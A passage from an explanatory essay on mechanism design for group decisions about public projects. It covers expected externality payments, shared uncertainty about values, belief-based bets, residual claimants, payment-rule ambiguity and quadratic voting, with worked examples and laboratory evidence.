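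If the stakes are high enough, no member can gain more than a tiny amount by lying, provided the others are honest. But honesty is not exactly the best reply, because the distribution a member announces also affects her other payments. If she misreports it slightly, she loses almost nothing in the bet and gains a little in those payments. Higher stakes reduce this temptation but make everyone's random gains and losses larger.

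The organiser can also calculate each member's payments from the other members' reports. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) uses the same idea in a different setting, where people report how competent they are. Each person faces a rule based on what everyone else reported, so her own report cannot change it. The average bias is only about 1/n higher than if the distribution were known in advance.

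In the expected externality mechanism, the rebates cause the difficulty. A member's report would not affect her own price, but it would affect the prices the others pay, and she receives a share of those payments. Suppose that everyone in the group of 101 knows the mean is zero and the organiser estimates only σ from the reports. A larger report then raises the estimate of σ for the others, which lowers their payments and therefore her rebate. This has the same effect as raising her own price by about half a percent, so she understates her value by about half a percent. Everyone understates in the same proportion, so the decision does not change.

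## What happens when the participants are unsure of the distribution too

Members of a real group seldom know the distribution of values much better than the organiser does. A resident who opposes a new road cannot tell whether she is an exception or the whole town has turned against new roads, and her own opposition is some evidence that it has. Economists model this with a common factor that nobody observes, such as the mood of the town. Given the state of this factor, members' values are independent draws from a distribution that everyone knows. But because members are unsure of the factor, an opponent rationally expects more opposition than a supporter does. This is called shared, aggregate or macro uncertainty.

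Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, explains why this uncertainty matters in large groups. With independent values, an organiser who knows the distribution hardly needs to ask a large group anything. With an unknown common factor, the average value can turn out high or low however large the group is, so she still has something to learn by asking. The assumption is also natural, because if members come from an unlimited population in which swapping any two people leaves all the probabilities unchanged, their values must have this structure.

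### Why the proof of honesty fails

The proof of honesty needs two tie densities to cancel, the member's own and the one in the organiser's formula. Under shared uncertainty, a member's belief about ties depends on her value, so her density is g(−r | v). The organiser does not know v and has to use a single density for everyone. The natural choice is g₀, the average over the possible states of the factor. If the others are honest, a member's best report then satisfies

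(9) r g₀(−r) = v g(−r | v).

This looks like equation (6), where the organiser had the wrong distribution and better information would have solved the problem. Here the organiser has made no mistake, but each member can use her own value to infer something about the other members that the organiser does not know when setting the payments.

Suppose every value in a group of 101 is the sum of a common part and a personal part, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The organiser expects the values of any 100 members to total zero, with a standard deviation of about 100. A member with value v attributes half of it to the common part, so she expects the others' values to total 50v, with a standard deviation of about 71.

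| Her value | Total she expects from the others | Her best report if they are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.46 |

The member who cares most reports the least. She takes her own enthusiasm as a sign that the others are enthusiastic too, so she thinks the project is safe and sees little point in paying for a large report. A member with a mild value thinks a tie is more likely than the organiser's average suggests, so she exaggerates. Opponents behave in the same way on the other side. (Weyl conjectured that a quadratic price for votes is usually nearly efficient under shared uncertainty, though biased towards the underdog.)

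### An example with three people

Shared uncertainty can also cause problems in the three-person example with values of −6 and 10. Suppose that, with probability 0.2, the project divides people and each member independently has a 1/2 chance of being a supporter. Otherwise, nobody is a supporter. Everyone knows these probabilities, but nobody knows at the start which case applies.

The organiser works out the payments for each case and averages them. In the divided case, a member should receive 2 more for reporting 10 than for reporting −6, as before. In the other case, a single report of 10 cannot change the decision, so the difference should be zero. The average difference is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

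An opponent's own value, however, lowers the probability she gives the divided case from 0.2 to 1/9. The probability that the case is divided and a given member is an opponent is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, and the probability that the other case holds and she is an opponent is 0.8. Given that she is an opponent, the divided case therefore has probability 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. If she reports 10, she loses 3 on average in the divided case and nothing in the other, so she expects to lose 3/9, or about 0.33. She receives 0.4 for the false report, so she expects to gain about 0.07 by lying.

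A supporter can infer that the group is divided. She reports honestly, because with a false report she would lose an average of 5 from the decision as well as the 0.4.

The damage may be slight, because there is an equilibrium with only a little lying, as in the earlier example with few supporters. Each opponent lies roughly once in 160 times, and the group loses about 0.2% of the 1.8 that the efficient decision is worth to it on average. But everyone reporting 10 is again an equilibrium, with an average loss of 13.2.

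The organiser might try to fix this by calculating the payment for each report using the beliefs that go with it. The payment for reporting −6 would then be 5/9, or about 0.56, using an opponent's beliefs, and the payment for reporting 10 would be 7, using a supporter's. This makes things much worse, because an opponent could now gain 6.4 in payments by reporting 10. Most of that difference has nothing to do with how her report affects the others. It arises because a report of 10 suggests that the others' values are higher, which raises the payment the organiser calculates.

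Charging each member her average pivotal tax removes that reward. An opponent would pay 0.22 and a supporter nothing, so in this example opponents would report honestly. But in general, a false report would still change the beliefs the organiser uses to set the price, so a member might lie to get a better one.

### A disputed possibility result

The example appears to contradict Proposition 2.2 in Hellwig's paper. According to the proposition, an organiser can average the payments over the states of the common factor in this way, and honesty remains an equilibrium for any decision rule that never drops the project because someone's value rises. In his notation, the three members have values of 0 or 16 and share the project's cost of 18 equally. His model also requires every value in the range to be possible, but giving the other values a tiny probability would not remove the opponent's gain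 of 0.07.

The proof goes wrong in the step that calculates what a member expects to be paid. The payments are averages based on the probabilities from before anyone knows her value, which is 0.2 for the divided case. The proof averages them again using the probability a member holds after learning her value, which is 1/9 for an opponent. By that calculation, reporting 10 would bring an opponent only 2/9, or 0.22, which is less than the 0.33 it costs her. But the organiser has already fixed the difference in payment at 0.4, and the opponent collects it whatever she believes about the group. The EconPapers record of Hellwig's work, updated in June 2026, lists no later version of the paper.

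Hellwig uses Proposition 2.2 to prove that some rule with a balanced budget always makes honesty an equilibrium under the efficient decision. The example does not refute that conclusion, since a majority vote without payments is efficient here and gives nobody a reason to lie. It shows only that the averaged payments can fail. (Hellwig also proves that for more than two people, no balanced payments that treat members alike can work for every distribution at once.)

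### Rewarding accurate forecasts

With three or more people, the organiser can use the link between values and beliefs. In the example, a supporter thinks that any other member is a supporter with probability 1/2, while an opponent thinks the probability is 1/18. A member who reports her value therefore also implies a forecast of other people's reports, and the organiser can reward accurate forecasts. *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2003) does this with a logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a member the highest expected reward for the forecast she believes. Gorelkina uses the same kind of reward for stated beliefs.

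In a simple version for three people, the organiser uses Ann's report as a forecast of Bea's, Bea's as a forecast of Cleo's, and Cleo's as a forecast of Ann's. Cleo pays Ann's reward, Ann pays Bea's, and Bea pays Cleo's. As in Gorelkina's scheme, each reward comes from a member who cannot influence it, so the budget balances.

Suppose the organiser sets the stake at 0.2 and scales the rewards so that a fifty-fifty forecast earns nothing. Ann's reward is then as follows.

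| Ann's report | If Bea reports −6 | If Bea reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.13 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann is an opponent, she thinks Bea is one too with probability 17/18, and she expects a reward of about 0.10 for reporting −6. If she reported 10 instead, she would lose that reward, which is larger than the 0.07 she would otherwise gain. Any stake above 0.14 is enough to keep her honest. The reward also gives supporters another reason to be honest.

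In the full version, each member makes two forecasts, one in each direction round the circle. In a larger group, each forecast covers everyone except the forecaster and the member who pays her.

### When the forecasts are enough

A scoring rule can reveal a lie about a value only if the lie implies a different forecast from the truth. D'Aspremont and colleagues (2003) prove that their scheme works for nearly all distributions if there are at least three people, each with at least two possible values. "Nearly all" means that any distribution for which the scheme fails has others arbitrarily close to it for which it works, and that where it works, it still works after any small enough change to the distribution. The organiser multiplies the rewards until they outweigh anything a member could gain by changing the decision. Apart from the distribution, she needs to know only the most that anyone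 would pay for such a change.

The rewards can outweigh any other motive, so the organiser could use them to support any decision rule, even one that adopts exactly the projects the group should reject. She could not do this if values were independent, but she could still achieve the efficient decision, because the expected externality payments already align each member's interests with the group's.

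This method never works with two people, because there is no third person to pay. Even with three people, there are some distributions for which no balanced rule works. D'Aspremont and colleagues constructed an example in which three people each have four possible types, and 16 of the 64 combinations of types are much more likely than the rest. They say that such examples are hard to find, although the many papers proving that efficient rules exist under various conditions give the opposite impression.

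A weaker condition is enough for the efficient decision. D'Aspremont and colleagues explain it by imagining that the organiser runs two bureaus. The first knows the members' possible preferences and proposes Groves payments, which make honesty dominant but usually leave a surplus or a deficit. The second knows the members' beliefs and has to divide that surplus or deficit among them without giving anyone a reason to lie. It can always do so if two members' values are independent of each other, or if one member has no private information and can absorb the difference. D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, show that the second bureau can handle any surplus or deficit if and only if every rule that makes honesty an equilibrium has a version with a balanced budget.

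Values and beliefs may also be only partly linked. Suppose nobody knows what share of a town's residents drive, and drivers differ in how much they want a road for purely personal reasons. All drivers then hold the same beliefs about the other residents, so their forecasts can't be used to tell a keen driver from a lukewarm one. *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes* (d'Aspremont and Crémer, 2024) combines the two kinds of payment for such cases. Expected externality payments make drivers honest about how much they care, and forecast rewards make residents honest about whether they drive.

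These proofs assume a finite number of possible values. If values vary continuously, members can still gain from very small misstatements, as they can under Gorelkina's scheme. Raising the stake makes those misstatements smaller but does not eliminate them.

### Auctions and voluntary participation

This use of correlated values comes from auction theory. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller who knows how bidders' values are correlated can offer them bets on one another's bids. The bets make the bidders honest, and the seller can keep the whole gain from trade on average, even though bidders are free to stay away. Her budget does not have to balance, because she covers the bets herself.

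D'Aspremont and his co-authors balance the budget, but their basic scheme requires members to take part. Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov (2008) asked when a rule can balance the budget if participation is voluntary. D'Aspremont and Crémer explain that this requires both Crémer and McLean's condition and another called "identifiability". The total gain must also be large enough to give each member what she could expect by refusing. Hellwig observes that Kosenok and Severinov's condition fails when members are interchangeable and linked only by a common factor. He leaves open whether some other rule could balance the budget in every case and still make everyone willing to join.

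### Objections to betting on beliefs

The first difficulty is the size of the bets, and d'Aspremont and colleagues warn that the scheme could require large side payments. Suppose each member has either a 45% or a 55% chance of being a supporter, with both cases equally likely. A supporter then puts the probability that another member is a supporter at 50.5%, and an opponent puts it at 49.5%. Because these forecasts are so similar, a member earns on average only 0.0002 more per unit of stake by giving an honest forecast than a false one. To cancel a gain of 1 from lying, the organiser would need a stake of 5,000, and each member would win or lose about 50 on a forecast.

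*Eliciting beliefs* (2013), which combines theory with an experiment, shows that scoring rules distort the forecasts of risk-averse people when the payments grow or when the forecaster has a financial stake in the event. Both conditions hold here, because the bets are large and members forecast the reports that will decide the project. In the three-person example, an opponent loses her bet when the member she forecasts is a supporter, which also makes the project more likely to pass. She could protect herself against losing twice by reporting 10.

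The organiser also has to know the correlation very precisely. If the chance of being a supporter is really 46% or 56%, each one percentage point higher than the organiser believes, an opponent thinks that another member is a supporter with a probability of about 50.5%. This is the forecast the organiser attributes to supporters. With a stake of 5,000, the opponent would expect to gain about 1 from the bet by posing as a supporter, as much as she was meant to gain by being honest. The Max Planck Institute's *Public Goods, Taxation, and Incentive Mechanisms; Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*, a report on the work of Hellwig's research group, adds that the organiser must also know what members believe about one another's beliefs, and calls this implausible.

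Zvika Neeman (2004), and Aviad Heifetz and Neeman (2006), raised a more basic objection, summarised in the Max Planck Institute report. Crémer and McLean's result needs a person's beliefs to reveal her preferences. If someone who values a good at ten has the same beliefs as someone who values it at zero, a seller cannot use a bet to tell them apart. The first person can always act like the second, so the seller cannot take her whole gain. Heifetz and Neeman argued that beliefs almost never reveal preferences once people's information can take infinitely many forms.

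Alia Gizatulina and Hellwig replied that under a different definition of "almost never", beliefs nearly always do. They also showed that the pattern in Neeman's large-group argument cannot arise if each member of a large group knows only a little about the rest. They did not want to defend the bets, which the Max Planck Institute report calls "artefacts of the mathematics", but they concluded that counting distributions is a poor way to criticise them.

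Neeman's objection matters less if the group wants the efficient decision and can compel people to take part. The expected externality payments can then keep members honest even if they have the same beliefs and different values, as with the drivers. His objection is more serious for a group that needs everyone's consent, because it must rely on bets to keep people from claiming compensation they do not need.

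Beliefs can also differ among people with the same value. If one supporter has seen a private poll and another has not, the organiser can no longer infer each supporter's forecast from the value she reports. D'Aspremont and colleagues allow for this by treating the two supporters as different types. The members then have to report what they know as well as what they want, and the organiser has to anticipate everything they might know.

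### Members with several distributions in mind, or none

All of these schemes assume that each member can assign a probability to every possibility. A member may instead have several distributions in mind and judge each report by the least favourable of them. In the original three-person example, the payments are based on an even chance of support. For an opponent, the least favourable distribution is the one with the most supporters, whether she lies or not. She is therefore honest if the highest share of supporters she considers possible is between about 21% and 79%. If she cannot rule out 90%, she lies, even if she thinks 50% is much more plausible.

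An opponent who knows nothing about the distribution and minimises her worst possible loss also lies, because a false report limits that loss to 6 instead of 8. The organiser could keep such members honest by returning to the pivotal tax, but then the budget would not balance.

Odahara uses the same caution to balance the budget. Before members report, the organiser publishes several payment rules and a procedure for choosing one of them without using the reports. Members know which rules are possible but not how likely each is, and they judge each report they could make by the rule that would leave them worst off.

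In the first example, Cleo blocked a project that Ann and Bea wanted, and her pivotal tax was 50. The organiser could publish two rules.

| Rule | Ann | Bea | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | receives 25 | receives 25 | pays 50 |
| B | pays nothing | pays nothing | pays nothing |

Rule A divides the tax revenue between Ann and Bea, and rule B returns it to Cleo. Both balance the budget, but rule A is worse for Cleo and rule B is worse for Ann and Bea. Each member therefore pays exactly her pivotal tax in her worst case, and this holds for every other set of reports. Honesty remains dominant for members who consider only the worst case, and the organiser needs no distribution of values.

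The arrangement depends on members not knowing how the organiser will choose between the rules. Odahara shows that if they know the exact probabilities, the method can repair only payments that already balance. If they know the probabilities roughly, the method still works, but the transfers must grow as the members' information improves. Odahara contrasts this with work by Guo (2019), who uses uncertainty about the transfers to create the incentives for honesty in the first place and relies on beliefs revealing preferences.

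Ann also has only a weak incentive to be honest here. Under rule A, she could increase her half of Cleo's tax by exaggerating, as with an ordinary rebate, and under rule B she would still pay nothing. If she had known the others' reports, even a tiny chance of rule A would have been enough to make her prefer to lie.

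## Whether any rule can do without the distribution

Polls, bets and forecast rewards are all meant to provide the distribution that the organiser lacks. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson asked for rules that would not need it. He objected that game theory treats one person's beliefs about another's preferences as common knowledge, and he thought its progress depended on analysing practical problems with less and less common knowledge. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) summarises his doctrine as recommending mechanisms that work under a wide range of distributions. The expected externality mechanism does not meet this standard, because every payment depends on the tie density.

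### Honesty whatever members believe

The strictest version of Wilson's demand is that honesty be an equilibrium whatever the members believe about one another. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, compared this with a second requirement, that honesty be a best reply to every combination of the others' true values. When each member cares only about her own value, the second requirement means that honesty is a dominant strategy. The two requirements are equivalent for a rule that sets the decision and the payments from reported values alone.

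If honesty is a dominant strategy, it is best under any belief. The converse also holds. If honesty is an equilibrium under all beliefs, it must be best for Ann even when she is certain that Bea's value is 20 and Cleo's is −70. Her average over the others' values then contains only this case, so honesty must be best in this case. The same argument works for every other pair of values, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Requiring honesty under all beliefs therefore rules out the averaging that balances the budget in the 1979 mechanism, and Green and Laffont's impossibility result applies again. No rule that asks only for values can be honest under all beliefs, efficient and balanced.

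A rule could also have members report their beliefs. *Robust Mechanism Design* shows that the equivalence can fail when the budget has to balance, so dominance is not always necessary for such rules. But the organiser then also has to get members to report their beliefs honestly, which Gorelkina's bets achieve only approximately.

### One common but unknown distribution

Requiring honesty under all beliefs may be stricter than a group needs, because it includes beliefs that nobody would hold. Hellwig assumes everyone knows that values are independent draws from one common distribution, and requires only that honesty be an equilibrium for every such distribution. Such a rule also works under shared uncertainty, because a report that is best in every state of the common factor is best on average over the states.

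With three or more members, this requirement looks weaker than dominance. A common distribution can make it almost certain that the other two members both have high values, or that both have low values. But the chance that one is high and the other low is never more than one half. A rule might therefore tempt a member to lie in the mixed case and deter her through the other two. Hellwig does not know whether any rule can exploit this. (With two members, a distribution can make any value of the other person almost certain, so the requirement is the same as dominance.)

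He proves that no rule can meet even this weaker requirement. For more than two people, no rule that treats members alike is efficient and balanced and also induces honest reports under every common distribution. He calls the general proof "a monster", but the proof for three people is short.

Suppose a project costs 12 and members value it at 0, 2 or 11 before paying for it. (Subtracting an equal share of the cost turns these values into −4, −2 and 7.) The project should go ahead when the values add up to more than 12. One member at 11 is not enough alone, but is enough with another member at 2 or 11.

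If almost everyone in the population values the project at 11, Ann is nearly certain that the other two will report 11, so the project will go ahead whatever she reports. Her report can then change only her payment, and if payments differed between reports, she would choose the report with the lowest payment. All three possible reports must therefore carry the same payment if she is to report honestly whatever her value. When everyone reports 11, each member pays 4, because the rule treats them alike. Ann must therefore also pay 4 if she reports 0 and the others report 11.

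In a population where almost everyone values the project at 0, Ann is nearly certain that the other two will report 0 and that the project will fail whatever she reports. Her payment again cannot depend on her report. Nobody pays when all three report 0, so Ann also pays nothing when she alone reports 11. Balance and equal treatment then require that the other two pay nothing too.

Since Ann gets zero from every report when the others report 0, her choice depends on the next most likely case. Let values of 11 be rare and values of 2 much rarer still. The next most likely case is then that one of the others reports 11 and the other reports 0. If Ann reports 0, the project fails and she pays nothing. If she reports 2 or 11, it goes ahead. Honesty now requires two things:

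- If her value is 2, she must not gain by reporting 0, so she can pay at most 2 for a report of 2.
- If her value is 11, she must not gain by reporting 2, so a report of 11 cannot cost more than a report of 2. It therefore costs at most 2 as well.

Finally, suppose that one member reports 0 and the other two report 11. The member who reports 0 pays 4, by the first argument, and the other two pay at most 2 each, by the second. So the group raises at most 8, which is less than the project's cost of 12.

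The two arguments use different populations. An organiser who knows the distribution has to satisfy the conditions for only one population, and the expected externality payments do so. The impossibility arises when the same payments have to work for both.

The theorem concerns only honest reporting, so a rule under which members lie could still produce efficient decisions. In the two-person example where the organiser misjudged the scale of values, both members exaggerated equally and the group still chose correctly. Eguia and colleagues study large groups of this kind, whose members share a distribution that the organiser does not know. They note that Bergemann and Morris had suggested studying this case.

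### Giving up balance

The pivotal tax is efficient and makes honesty a dominant strategy, but it takes money out of the group. Under Hellwig's formula, a member pays only if her value has the same sign as the group's total and is larger in size, and she then pays the difference. In the first example, Cleo's value was −70 and the total was −20, so she paid 50.

In a large group, the total is usually much larger than any one person's value. Hellwig proves that if values are bounded, the chance that anyone pays falls to zero as the group grows. Even so, the waste is not always negligible, because the expected revenue grows without limit when the mean value is zero. By equation (5), the average member of a large group pays σ/(2√(2πn)), so all n members together pay about 0.2σ√n.

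The next table shows how both can be true when values are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The last column gives the expected gain from the efficient decision over a coin flip.

| Members | Chance that anyone pays | Average revenue when someone pays | Expected revenue | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 8.5 | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 830 | 11.5 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 83,000 | 115 | 230 |

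Payments are rare, but when they happen a large part of the group pays at once. Suppose the total is 0.3 in a group of 10,000. The roughly 3,500 supporters with values above 0.3 are then all decisive, and they pay 0.35 each on average, or about 1,200 altogether. If the group becomes a hundred times larger, such a close result is ten times less likely but produces a hundred times as much revenue, so the expected revenue is ten times as high.

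Hellwig also shows that the expected revenue per head falls to zero as the group grows. However, the gain per head from making the right decision falls just as fast. When the mean value is zero, the tax takes about half of the gain, however large the group is.

A non-zero mean changes this. In the group of 101 with σ = 1 and a mean of 0.5, the members together pay less than 0.0001 on average, for a project worth about 50. Xi and Xie credit Green and Laffont, and Rafael Rob, with showing that expected revenue goes to zero in large groups when the project is free. That result cannot hold when the mean is exactly zero.

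Hashimoto and Shiozawa (2016) prove in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money* that the loss can also grow without limit when a group is copied repeatedly. For example, half the members of a group might value the project at 1 and the other half at −1. If the organiser breaks the tie by adopting the project, every supporter is decisive and pays 1.

The organiser could try to return part of the money through rebates that do not depend on the recipient's own report, a method developed by Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo. Cavallo's version gives each bidder an equal share of the least revenue that the auction could raise, given the others' bids. In Odahara's example of an auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, it returns about 2.67 of the 6 collected.

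In a choice between two options, this method pays no rebate. Suppose that values lie between −1 and 1 and that the others' reports favour the project. If Ann reported 1, the total would be at least 1, so no one's value could exceed the total and nobody would pay. The least possible revenue is therefore always zero, and so is Ann's rebate.

### Giving up one member's say

The group can keep all the money if it ignores one person's value. Before anyone reports, the organiser picks a member whose report will not count. The others use the pivotal tax among themselves, and the excluded member receives whatever they pay. She is called the residual claimant, or a "sink" by Nath and Sandholm, who trace the idea to Green and Laffont. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone else, because nobody who pays the tax gets any of it back. The budget balances, and the organiser does not need to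 know the distribution of values.

The next table applies this rule to Ann, Bea and Cleo, whose values are 30, 20 and −70.

| Residual claimant | Total of the other two | Decision | Payment | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −50 | reject | Cleo pays Ann 20 | 0 |
| Bea | −40 | reject | Cleo pays Bea 30 | 0 |
| Cleo | 50 | adopt | none | −20 |

If the organiser draws the claimant by lot, as Boi Faltings proposed in the mid-2000s, the group loses 6.67 on average. With the ordinary pivotal tax, it would make the right decision but lose 50. Hashimoto and Shiozawa prove that no other rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy could leave some members better off than the random draw does in some cases without ever making anyone worse off. The same is true of majority voting, so neither the random draw nor majority voting is better for everyone in every case.

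Leaving someone out changes the decision only if she would have been decisive, which is rare in a large group. If values are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the residual-claimant rule achieves √((n − 1)/n) of the efficient gain. The excluded member's value averages zero, so the group gets, on average, the gain that n − 1 members would get on their own.

| Share of the efficient gain that the group keeps | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
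|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87% | 82% | 80% |
| Pivotal tax, with the revenue lost | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| Residual claimant | 82% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Expected externality mechanism, with the right distribution | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hashimoto and Shiozawa simulated groups of three to ten and concluded that the random version was more efficient than either voting or the ordinary pivotal tax. By these formulas, voting does slightly better in a group of three, but the residual claimant does much better in a group of eleven.

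The rule also limits the worst-case loss. If values lie between −1 and 1, a group with a fixed claimant can never lose more than 1, and Nath and Sandholm show that drawing the claimant by lot roughly halves this. A majority vote among 101 people could lose nearly 50, if 51 of them barely favour the project and the other 50 strongly oppose it. A better lottery may exist, because for two people, drawing a claimant by lot can lose half of the largest possible value, while Nath and Sandholm's calculations show only that every balanced rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy must sometimes lose at least a fifth.

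They also state that any such rule that treats the options alike and involves no chance must ignore somebody. This is false for two options, because a majority vote among an odd number of people meets all these conditions and counts everyone's vote. Their proof uses a description of honest rules that applies only when there are at least three options.

The residual claimant rule also has weaknesses. Eguia and colleagues object that members must be able to pay large sums. A decisive member pays the actual loss she causes, which can be almost as large as her own value, whereas an expected externality payment in a large group is small. The claimant can also collude with another member. If Ann is the claimant, she can ask Bea to report 60 instead of 20. The project still fails, Cleo pays Ann 60 instead of 20, and Bea loses nothing by lying.

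### Near-efficiency in large groups

The conflict disappears in the limit of an infinitely large population. Bierbrauer and Hellwig describe a rule that asks people for their values, provides the public good if the average exceeds the cost per head, and divides the cost equally. Nobody can affect the decision or her own payment, so everyone may as well be honest.

This is a weak reason for honesty, because in any real group a report has some small chance of changing the decision, and equal cost shares do not discourage members from exaggerating. Hellwig interprets the rule as the limit of the pivotal tax as the group grows. A real group would still need the tax, even though most members would never pay it.

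Xi and Xie consider large groups of n members who can refuse to take part. Nobody dislikes the project, but it costs money. The organiser needs to know only the mean value, μ. She builds the project if the reports add up to at least nμ minus a margin that grows slightly faster than √n. If it is built, each member pays the lowest report with which it would still have been built, given the others' reports. For most members this is zero. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy, and no honest member pays more than her value.

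If the cost grows more slowly than √n, the expected payments eventually cover it and the lost share of the efficient gain goes to zero. If the cost grows faster than √n, the chance of building the project goes to zero under any rule that keeps honesty a dominant strategy, lets members refuse and covers its costs on average.

The limit is √n because a member pays only when the project would fail without her support. The chance of this is at most proportional to 1/√n, so n members pay a total at most proportional to √n. Suppose 10,000 people have values drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The project is worth about 10,000 to them, but no such rule can raise more than about 40 on average. Such a rule therefore cannot pay for a road whose cost rises in proportion to the number of residents, however much they want it.

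These rules balance the budget only on average, and the organiser still has to know the mean. Another approach fixes a quadratic price for influence without using the distribution, but the decision is then only approximately efficient.

### Uncertainty about the payment rule

Odahara's proposal of August 2026, which balanced the budget in the example with Ann, Bea and Cleo, needs only two payment rules in a group of any size. Before anyone reports, the organiser divides the members into two groups. Under the first rule, everyone pays her pivotal tax, and the members of the second group share all the revenue as a rebate. Under the second rule, the first group gets the rebate instead. Under either rule, transfers sum to zero and nobody pays more than her pivotal tax. Odahara proves that the same method works for any payment rule that never runs a deficit.

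As in the earlier example, members must judge every report by the payment rule that is worst for them, and they must not know how likely each rule is. The proposal also makes some further assumptions:

- Members must not learn the probabilities from experience. A group that used the method for many decisions would see how often each rule came up.
- Nobody may be able to influence the choice of rule. Odahara suggests basing it on an outside event that happens after the reports and that an auditor can check.
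- Members must not be able to insure themselves against the choice of rule, because insurance would remove the uncertainty on which the method depends.

Partial knowledge of the probabilities makes the payments larger. Suppose members know a minimum probability for each rule, and these minimums add up to 80%. The organiser then has to recalculate the payments, and Odahara shows that the members' largest possible payments must add up to the revenue divided by the remaining 20%. In the example with a revenue of 50, they add up to 250, so at least one of the three members could have to pay 83 or more, compared with Cleo's original tax of 50. As the minimums' total approaches 100%, the possible payments grow without limit.

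The organiser can still balance the budget if members are somewhat optimistic and judge each report by a weighted average of the worst and best payment rules, as long as the weight on the worst is more than 1/n. But the organiser has to know that weight to calculate the payments, and a member may then have to pay more than her original tax.

Odahara recommends conventional rebates when someone outside the group can keep the leftover money, because they do not depend on such pessimism. Cavallo's rebates return nothing in a choice between two options, so a residual claimant is the more relevant alternative. A group of 101 that chooses a claimant from its members by lot also balances its budget exactly. If values are normally distributed with a mean of zero, it loses 0.5% of the efficient gain on average, however optimistic or well informed its members are.

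## Quadratic payments, which need less information

In a large group whose values average zero, a member's expected externality payment is roughly proportional to the square of the value they report. Two later rules charge a quadratic price in groups of any size and balance the budget by returning the money to the members. The organiser does not need to know the whole distribution of values to use either rule.

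### Goeree and Zhang's bidding rule

Under Goeree and Zhang's rule, each member bids for the option she prefers, and the option with the larger total wins. Each member pays the quadratic cost in equation (5) and receives an equal share of what the others pay. If the mean is zero, the organiser needs only the group's size and the standard deviation, σ, to set the price.

In a large group, honest bidding is an equilibrium, and the share of the efficient gain that the group achieves approaches 100% as the group grows. In a smaller group, the price is slightly wrong, so honest bidding is only approximately best. Goeree and Zhang computed equilibrium bids for eleven people with normally distributed values. The bids are close to honest for values within two standard deviations of zero, which covers about 95% of voters. Even with a few voters, the rule loses very little of the efficient gain.

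### The laboratory elections

Goeree and Zhang compared bidding with majority voting in an experiment with 250 subjects from the University of Zürich and ETH, split into ten groups of three and twenty groups of eleven. A subject's value was 10 (a moderate) or 70 (an extremist), and she gained that amount if her option won and lost it otherwise. The subjects used both rules side by side for 20 rounds. Each group then chose one rule by majority vote and used it for another 20 rounds.

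| Group size | Surplus lost under voting | Surplus lost under bidding | Groups that chose bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 7% | 4 of 10 |
| 11 | 28% | 13% | 18 of 20 |

The losses come from the second half of the experiment and are scaled so that a coin flip would lose 100%. Since only two groups of eleven chose voting, Goeree and Zhang compared the bidding groups with what error-free voting would have achieved for the same values. This comparison favours voting only slightly, because 0.7% of actual votes went against the voter's own interest.

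Bidding did better because it sometimes chose the better outcome when a minority with strong preferences had a larger total value than the majority. In groups of eleven, voting gets −100% of the surplus in such rounds, while bidding got 43% at the normal price and 55% at the doubled price that half of these groups paid. When the majority had the larger total value, bidding got more than 90%, but error-free voting would have got 100%.

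Small groups were less keen on bidding. Some subjects complained that a member could bid nothing and still collect a share of the others' payments, which is easier to notice among three people than among eleven. Also, in about a quarter of the rounds, all three members wanted the same option, so they had no disagreement to settle.

Moderates bought too many votes in every treatment. In groups of three, they bid 1.61 on average instead of 1, while extremists bid 4.39 instead of 5. Both types spent roughly the same fraction of their value on bids, as if they were considering what they could afford rather than their chance of being decisive. When the price is quadratic, people who spend in proportion to their value bid in proportion to its square root. An extremist who cares seven times as much as a moderate would then bid √7, or about 2.6, times as much, which is close to the observed ratio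 of 2.7.

These bids were good enough here because an extremist still outbid two moderates, but that would not always happen. If Ann, Bea and Cleo had values of 30, 20 and −70 and bid the square roots of the sizes of their values, Ann and Bea would win by 9.9 to 8.4, and the group would adopt a project it should reject.

The moderates' overbidding also changed who gained. In theory, both types should do better under bidding than under voting. Moderates did in every treatment, but extremists did only in groups of three. In groups of eleven, extremists did about as well under bidding as under voting when bids were normally priced, and worse when the price was doubled.

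For eleven people, the price was almost exactly the expected externality payment for these values. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond sensibly, if not precisely, to payments of this kind. It provides little evidence about how the original mechanism depends on the distribution, because the experimenters chose a symmetric distribution and told the subjects what it was. The only mistake they tested was doubling the price, an error of scale that should be harmless in theory. They also capped bids at 10, so nobody could try to buy the whole decision. Goeree and Zhang did not test a case in which nobody knows beforehand which side cares more, and left it for later work.

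### Quadratic voting

Weyl's quadratic voting doesn't need the estimate of σ either. Each member buys any number of votes, including fractions, and pays the square of that number. She then receives an equal share of what the others pay. The side with more votes wins. Weyl drew the idea partly from unpublished 1979 work by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser. In their scheme, people divide a stock of points among several public goods, and their influence on each good is the square root of the points they spend on it.

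Let b be the number of votes a member buys, with a minus sign if she opposes the project, and let B be the total that the others buy. If her value is v, her expected utility, apart from the refund, is

(10) v · Pr(B > −b) − b².

Buying slightly more votes raises the chance of adoption at the rate g(−b), where g now stands for the density of B. The cost rises at the rate 2b. Her best purchase makes the extra benefit equal to the extra cost:

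(11) b = v g(−b) / 2.

She therefore buys a number of votes equal to half her value times the tie density. If the tie density is the same for everyone, all members buy votes in the same proportion to their values, and the side with the greater total value gets more votes.

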